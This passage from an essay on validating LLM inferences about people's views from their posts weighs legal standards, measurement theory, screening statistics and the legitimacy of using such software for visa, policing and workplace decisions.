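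An agency that took "real-world outcomes" seriously could not rely on annotators' labels alone. But the memorandum exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and small pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Officials can also argue that a flag was not a principal basis for their decision because they read the posts themselves. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so a visa holder could not sue to enforce it.

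Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compare the new memorandum with the 2024 version it replaced, which Friedler had contributed to. They find that most of the structure survived the change of president, including the duty to stop using systems that do not comply. The new version gives bias a lower priority and no longer lists online monitoring of students among the uses presumed to need its precautions.

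American courts have a more demanding test for expert evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told judges to check that an expert's method is scientifically valid. Judges can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. The method must also fit the question. The Court gave the example that the phase of the moon can help show whether a night was dark, but not whether somebody behaved irrationally that night.

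A sympathy score would be hard to admit under *Daubert* because nobody knows its error rate. But *Daubert* governs trials in federal courts and many state courts. It does not apply when a consular officer revokes a visa, and immigration judges do not have to follow the federal rules of evidence. The government might therefore be able to deport someone using a score that a judge would exclude from a civil trial.

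### Stricter models

The testing profession sets its rules in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education published the current edition in 2014. Like Messick, these groups treat validity as a property of an interpretation for a particular use, so a test's publisher has to state and support each intended interpretation. Anyone who uses the test in a new way must justify that use. By this rule, an agency that buys a tool built to track opinions about shampoo and uses it to screen visa holders cannot rely on the vendor's evidence.

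The *Standards* describe five sources of evidence:

- the content of the test
- the mental processes by which people arrive at their answers
- how the parts of the test relate to one another
- how scores relate to other measures and outcomes
- the consequences of using the test

The usual comparison of an AI's inferences with readers' labels shows only how the inferences relate to another measure. Gathering evidence about mental processes would require finding out why people write such posts, for example by interviewing a few dozen authors. The *Standards* also warn schools against basing a major decision about a pupil on a single test score.

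Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement, developed a way to organise such evidence. People who propose a use first write out the chain of inferences from the observation to the decision. They then seek evidence for each link, beginning with the most doubtful.

Using a theory test to decide which learner drivers get a licence requires evidence that the answers are marked correctly, that the chosen questions represent all those that could have been asked, that people who know the rules on paper also apply them on the road, and that a licence should depend on the result. Perfect marking cannot make up for questions that have nothing to do with driving. In Kane's scheme, more ambitious conclusions need more evidence, so an agency that claims less has less to prove.

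In medicine, an accurate test should also help patients. Researchers ask whether the test detects the disease, then whether the result changes what doctors do, and finally whether patients live longer or better. A test can detect disease without helping patients. The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening followed more than 200,000 women and reported its main results on deaths in 2021. Yearly blood tests found more cancers early but did not reduce deaths from the disease. In an earlier American trial, 3,285 women had false alarms, 1,080 of them had surgery as a result, and 163 of those had a serious complication.

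A school's software could likewise identify distressed pupils correctly without helping them, if the only counsellor has no free appointments until March.

Threat assessment specialists wrote a checklist, VISOR-P, for people considering buying software that assesses the risk of violence from language. They advise buyers not to use a tool, or at least to reconsider, if the answer to any question on the checklist is no.

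| Item | Question | How it applies to an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Did the developers make a valid comparison between violent and non-violent people's texts? | Terrorists' manifestos against blogs about kitchens would fail |
| Indicators | Is it clear which features of language the tool uses and how it measures them? | The developer can publish the definition in the prompt but cannot list everything the model responds to |
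| Scientific quality | Have researchers validated the tool in peer-reviewed studies? | Any study covers one model and one prompt, which the vendor may since have changed |
| Openness | Is it clear which data the developers used and how the tool reaches its result? | Usually not, since companies seldom disclose all their training data |
| Relevance | Do the features bear on the outcome? | Mentions of a target do, but place names and prayers do not |
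| Performance | Have the developers reported results on texts that they did not use to build the tool? | The texts should also come from a different source |

The specialists knew of no tool that met all six conditions. A strict reading of the items on indicators and openness would rule out every LLM, however well it performed. That seems too strict for uses where outsiders can test the model thoroughly and a mistake does little harm, but it is reasonable when somebody may lose their liberty and has to be able to challenge the result. The checklist is also too lenient in one respect, because none of its items covers how rare violent people are. A tool could therefore pass every item and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

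### A ladder of uses

Seven requirements seem to follow from the models: a written definition, reliability, a comparison with the truth, sufficient precision at the real base rate, error rates for each language and group, a way to contest the result, and monitoring. Every use requires a definition, reliability and monitoring. Without a written definition, nobody can say what counts as an error. A label that changes when someone rewords the prompt is a poor basis for even a minor use. Monitoring is necessary because slang, models and the people who post all change. The other four requirements depend on the consequences for the person who wrote the post.

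| Use | Compare the output with | Precision at the real base rate | Errors by language and group | Way to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on groups | A random hand-labelled sample, or authors' own answers if the claim is about their views | Can be low if researchers correct the total | For every group they compare | Not needed if nobody can trace a result to a person |
| Sorting posts for a reader | Trained readers | High enough to save the reader time | Mainly missed cases | The reader can overrule the ranking |
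| Offering help | Authors' own reports | A few per cent may be enough | Mainly missed cases | Authors can dismiss the offer and turn the feature off |
| Opening an investigation | What earlier investigations found | At least as high as for other leads that justify the same step | Mainly false alarms | Independent checks at the time, and notice afterwards where possible |
| Adverse action | Verified facts about the people flagged | High for the whole case, with a flag never enough alone | False alarms, with a large gap ruling out the use | The person sees the evidence and answers it before the decision |

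Suppose a bus company in the city where the depot burned wants to use an LLM to analyse the local forum. It could start by estimating what share of posts approve of the fire. Many of the labels can be wrong as long as somebody reads a random sample of posts and uses it to correct the total. This is safe only while the results are not linked to individuals. The European Commission makes a similar distinction for migration, where statistics about flows of travellers are not high-risk unless a system applies them to a named traveller.

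The company's moderator might next ask the model to put the worst posts at the top of her queue. She would still make every decision herself, but on a busy day she may never reach the posts at the bottom. The company should therefore have her read a few dozen low-ranked posts each week to find out what the model misses. Ranking also matters under the EU's draft guidelines, where software that files the documents in a visa application into fixed categories can escape the high-risk rules only if it does not rank them by importance or leave any out.

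The model could also show a helpline number to drivers who seem distressed. Its judgments should be checked against what drivers say about themselves in confidence, because human readers miss a lot of distress and see some that isn't there. If the software works well in English but misses half of the distressed drivers who write in Polish, the Polish speakers get less help, and the company would never learn this from complaints. To find out whether the offer helps, the company could show it to a random half of the drivers the software picks out and later ask both halves how they are. It must not tell managers who saw the offer, because that would put a mark on those drivers' records.

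When the company or the police use a flag to start an inquiry, they need to know what earlier inquiries found. A flag that leads to real evidence one time in 50 might justify reading the rest of a public thread but not searching a driver's locker. Officers cannot always tell a suspect that they are investigating, so somebody outside the team should examine a sample of cases. If an inquiry finds nothing, the agency should delete the flag. Otherwise the next officer will see that the driver has "come to attention before", and the mistaken flag will look like further evidence.

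Dismissing the driver, like refusing a visa or making an arrest, needs evidence about that particular person. The 75 per cent probability that federal judges associate with "clear and convincing" proof is a sensible minimum for taking away someone's job or right to stay in a country, and it should apply to all the evidence in the file taken together. If the company has only the model's flag, it has no case, because the flag shows only that the post resembles others.

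### One claim, checked against the whole list

Suppose an official wants to conclude that a visa holder sympathises with a banned group. The visa holder is a doctoral student in chemistry who posted this in her first language:

> So proud of our boys tonight.

That evening the group had attacked a barracks in her country. The national football team had also won a semi-final.

The official first needs a definition of sympathy, which can mean anything from understanding the group's cause to helping it. American immigration law sets a narrower test, excluding foreigners who "endorse or espouse" terrorist activity. That test concerns what a person has said, which readers can at least examine.

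The agency can measure reliability by giving the post to several trained readers who speak the language, running a few models with several wordings of the definition, and recording how often the answers agree. In this case the answers would probably split between the barracks and the football. If the readers and models all chose the barracks because nobody had told them about the match, their agreement would not be evidence that this reading was correct.

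The claim fails at the comparison with the truth, because people who support banned groups rarely admit it to officials. A list experiment can partly solve this problem. Researchers ask a random half of a sample how many of four harmless statements they agree with, and ask the other half the same question with a fifth statement added, such as one supporting the group. Nobody reveals which statements they chose, but the difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who support the group. If the averages are 2.00 and 2.05, the estimate is 5 per cent. The method could supply a base rate for the software's calculations, but it cannot check the software's label for the chemist, because it does not show whether she is a supporter.

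In the earlier example of 50,000 students, if endorsing an attack counts as sympathy, only about 8 per cent of the software's flags would be correct. To raise that to 75 per cent, the software would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5 per cent to 0.15 per cent, wrongly flagging about 75 students instead of 2,488. Nobody has shown that any system achieves this for sympathy.

The agency would also need that figure for each language it screens, because a model that performs well on English posts may do worse on posts in the chemist's dialect.

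Before any decision, she should see the post, the translation and the reason for the suspicion, and have time to reply. She could settle the matter with a photograph of herself at the match. Afterwards, the agency should count how many decisions officials reverse. A low number would not prove the rest correct, since some people leave the country because they cannot afford a lawyer.

A strong case is hard to make because every link in Kane's chain has to hold. The official has to believe that the account is hers, that the post refers to the attack, that it approves of the attack, that she meant it, and that she still thinks so. If the official were 90 per cent sure of each link, given the ones before it, the probability of the whole claim would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. For the whole claim to reach 75 per cent, the official would have to be about 94 per cent sure of each link.

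The agency could support a smaller claim, for instance that an account in her name published a post that most trained readers took as praise for an attack. That claim would justify asking her about the post.

### How large a test has to be

An agency that wants to use software to find rare targets has to show that the software almost never flags anyone else. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a target and the software flags 90 per cent of targets. With a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, slightly fewer than half of its flags will be correct.

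Suppose the true false-positive rate is q, and the agency tests the software on n people whom it has verified not to have the property. If errors are independent, the chance that the software flags none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − q) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

If a test on n people finds no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true error rate is q ≈ 3/n, since ln(1 − q) is very close to −q when q is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 people with no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. To show that it is below one in 10,000, the agency needs to test about 30,000 people and find no errors.

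If the software makes any mistakes, the test has to be larger.

| False alarms in the test | People needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

Software with a true error rate of one in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, would have only a 22 per cent chance of passing the smallest of these tests, which requires judging 30,000 people without a mistake. These must be 30,000 different people. Thirty thousand posts by 300 people would not be enough, because a model that misreads one person's sense of humour will keep misreading it. An agency that screens posts in ten languages would need a test of this size for each.

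The agency does not have to investigate all 30,000 people to count the false alarms. If the property is very rare, almost everyone in a random sample lacks it, and only the people the software flags can be false alarms. The agency can run the software on the sample and thoroughly investigate only those people. For planned attacks, this might be a handful of people. The method fails for sympathy, because even a thorough investigation may not reveal what somebody privately thinks.

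Software that never flags anyone could also produce a clean result, so the agency has to test recall separately. By the same rule, finding all of 30 verified cases shows that the software misses no more than about 10 per cent. Thirty is a small number of cases for distress or support for a political party, but it would be a large number for people who were planning an attack and whose earlier writing survives. Developers have probably already trained their software on many of those texts.

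### Objections to a strict standard

These requirements apply to a person's judgement as much as to a model's. Human judges often do no better than models, as officials may point out, and LLMs matched authors' own emotion labels more closely than strangers did. But a decision should not rest on either judgement if neither meets the requirements.

Imperfect software is easier to justify when someone has to make the decision anyway. An officer must grant or refuse each visa application, so the fair test is to compare officers working alone with officers using the software on the same applications. If the software reduced wrongful refusals by a third, it would be unreasonable to reject it because it still made mistakes. But when an agency monitors people who already have visas, every false alarm is an additional harm, because nobody would otherwise have read most of their posts.

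Another objection is that the standard amounts to a ban, which is true at present for adverse action based on inferred sympathy. Officials could still act on payments, threats, membership or an explicit endorsement that the author does not dispute. A US precedent is the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which forbids most private employers to use lie detectors on staff and applicants, though it exempts governments. The other uses on the ladder remain open to anyone willing to run the tests. A research team can meet the requirements for its use in a few weeks, and a school could meet those for offering help if a few hundred pupils cooperated.

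Under a ban of this kind, an agency might leave alone someone who later attacks somebody. In an emergency, an agency may have to use a tool before the tests are finished. It should then take only steps it can reverse, such as reading further or asking questions, and set a date on which the exception expires.

Others can test software without revealing how it works, although agencies also argue that secrecy prevents publication. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, does this for face recognition. Companies submit their programs, and the laboratory runs them on photographs that it keeps private and publishes the error rates, including separate figures for different groups of people. A similar laboratory could keep a private collection of posts in many languages and test each new version of a product on it. Face recognition is easier to test because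 the laboratory knows whether two photographs show the same person. For distress, the collection would need labels from the people who wrote the posts. For sympathy, the lack of any true labels is a bigger obstacle than secrecy.

### A valid measure can still be illegitimate

Suppose software could tell without error, from a year of someone's posts, how they had voted. Most democracies use a secret ballot so that employers, landlords and officials cannot reward or punish people for their votes. Such software would defeat that purpose, and it would do more damage than error-prone software because it would leave no doubt about how someone had voted.

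Validity concerns whether a conclusion about a person is true, and legitimacy concerns whether anyone has the right to draw it or act on it. The two are easy to confuse because critics of these systems often begin with the errors the systems make. A government can respond to that criticism by promising a better model, but a better model would not have resolved the objections of the American judges who ruled against deporting foreign students for their speech.

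Messick thought that validating a test included examining the consequences of using it, while critics of that view reserve "validity" for the accuracy of the interpretation. Because the word is used in both senses, a buyer should not take a vendor's certificate that a product is "valid" as assurance that its use is acceptable. Similarly, a system that meets every high-risk requirement of the EU's AI Act can still be unlawful under other legislation, such as European data-protection law, which gives special protection to information about political opinions.

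Governments have a reasonable case for caring about some beliefs. Few people would want someone who openly hopes for a massacre to guard a nuclear power station, and states have more freedom to choose which foreigners to admit than to punish their own citizens. The case is strongest when the belief bears directly on a job or a danger and the person has expressed it publicly. It is much weaker for a general search through the posts of people nobody suspects of anything.

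To test whether software can identify sympathisers, an agency would need to establish the private political views of thousands of people, most of them innocent, and keep a record of who they were. It should decide whether it may hold that record before it pays anyone to compile it.
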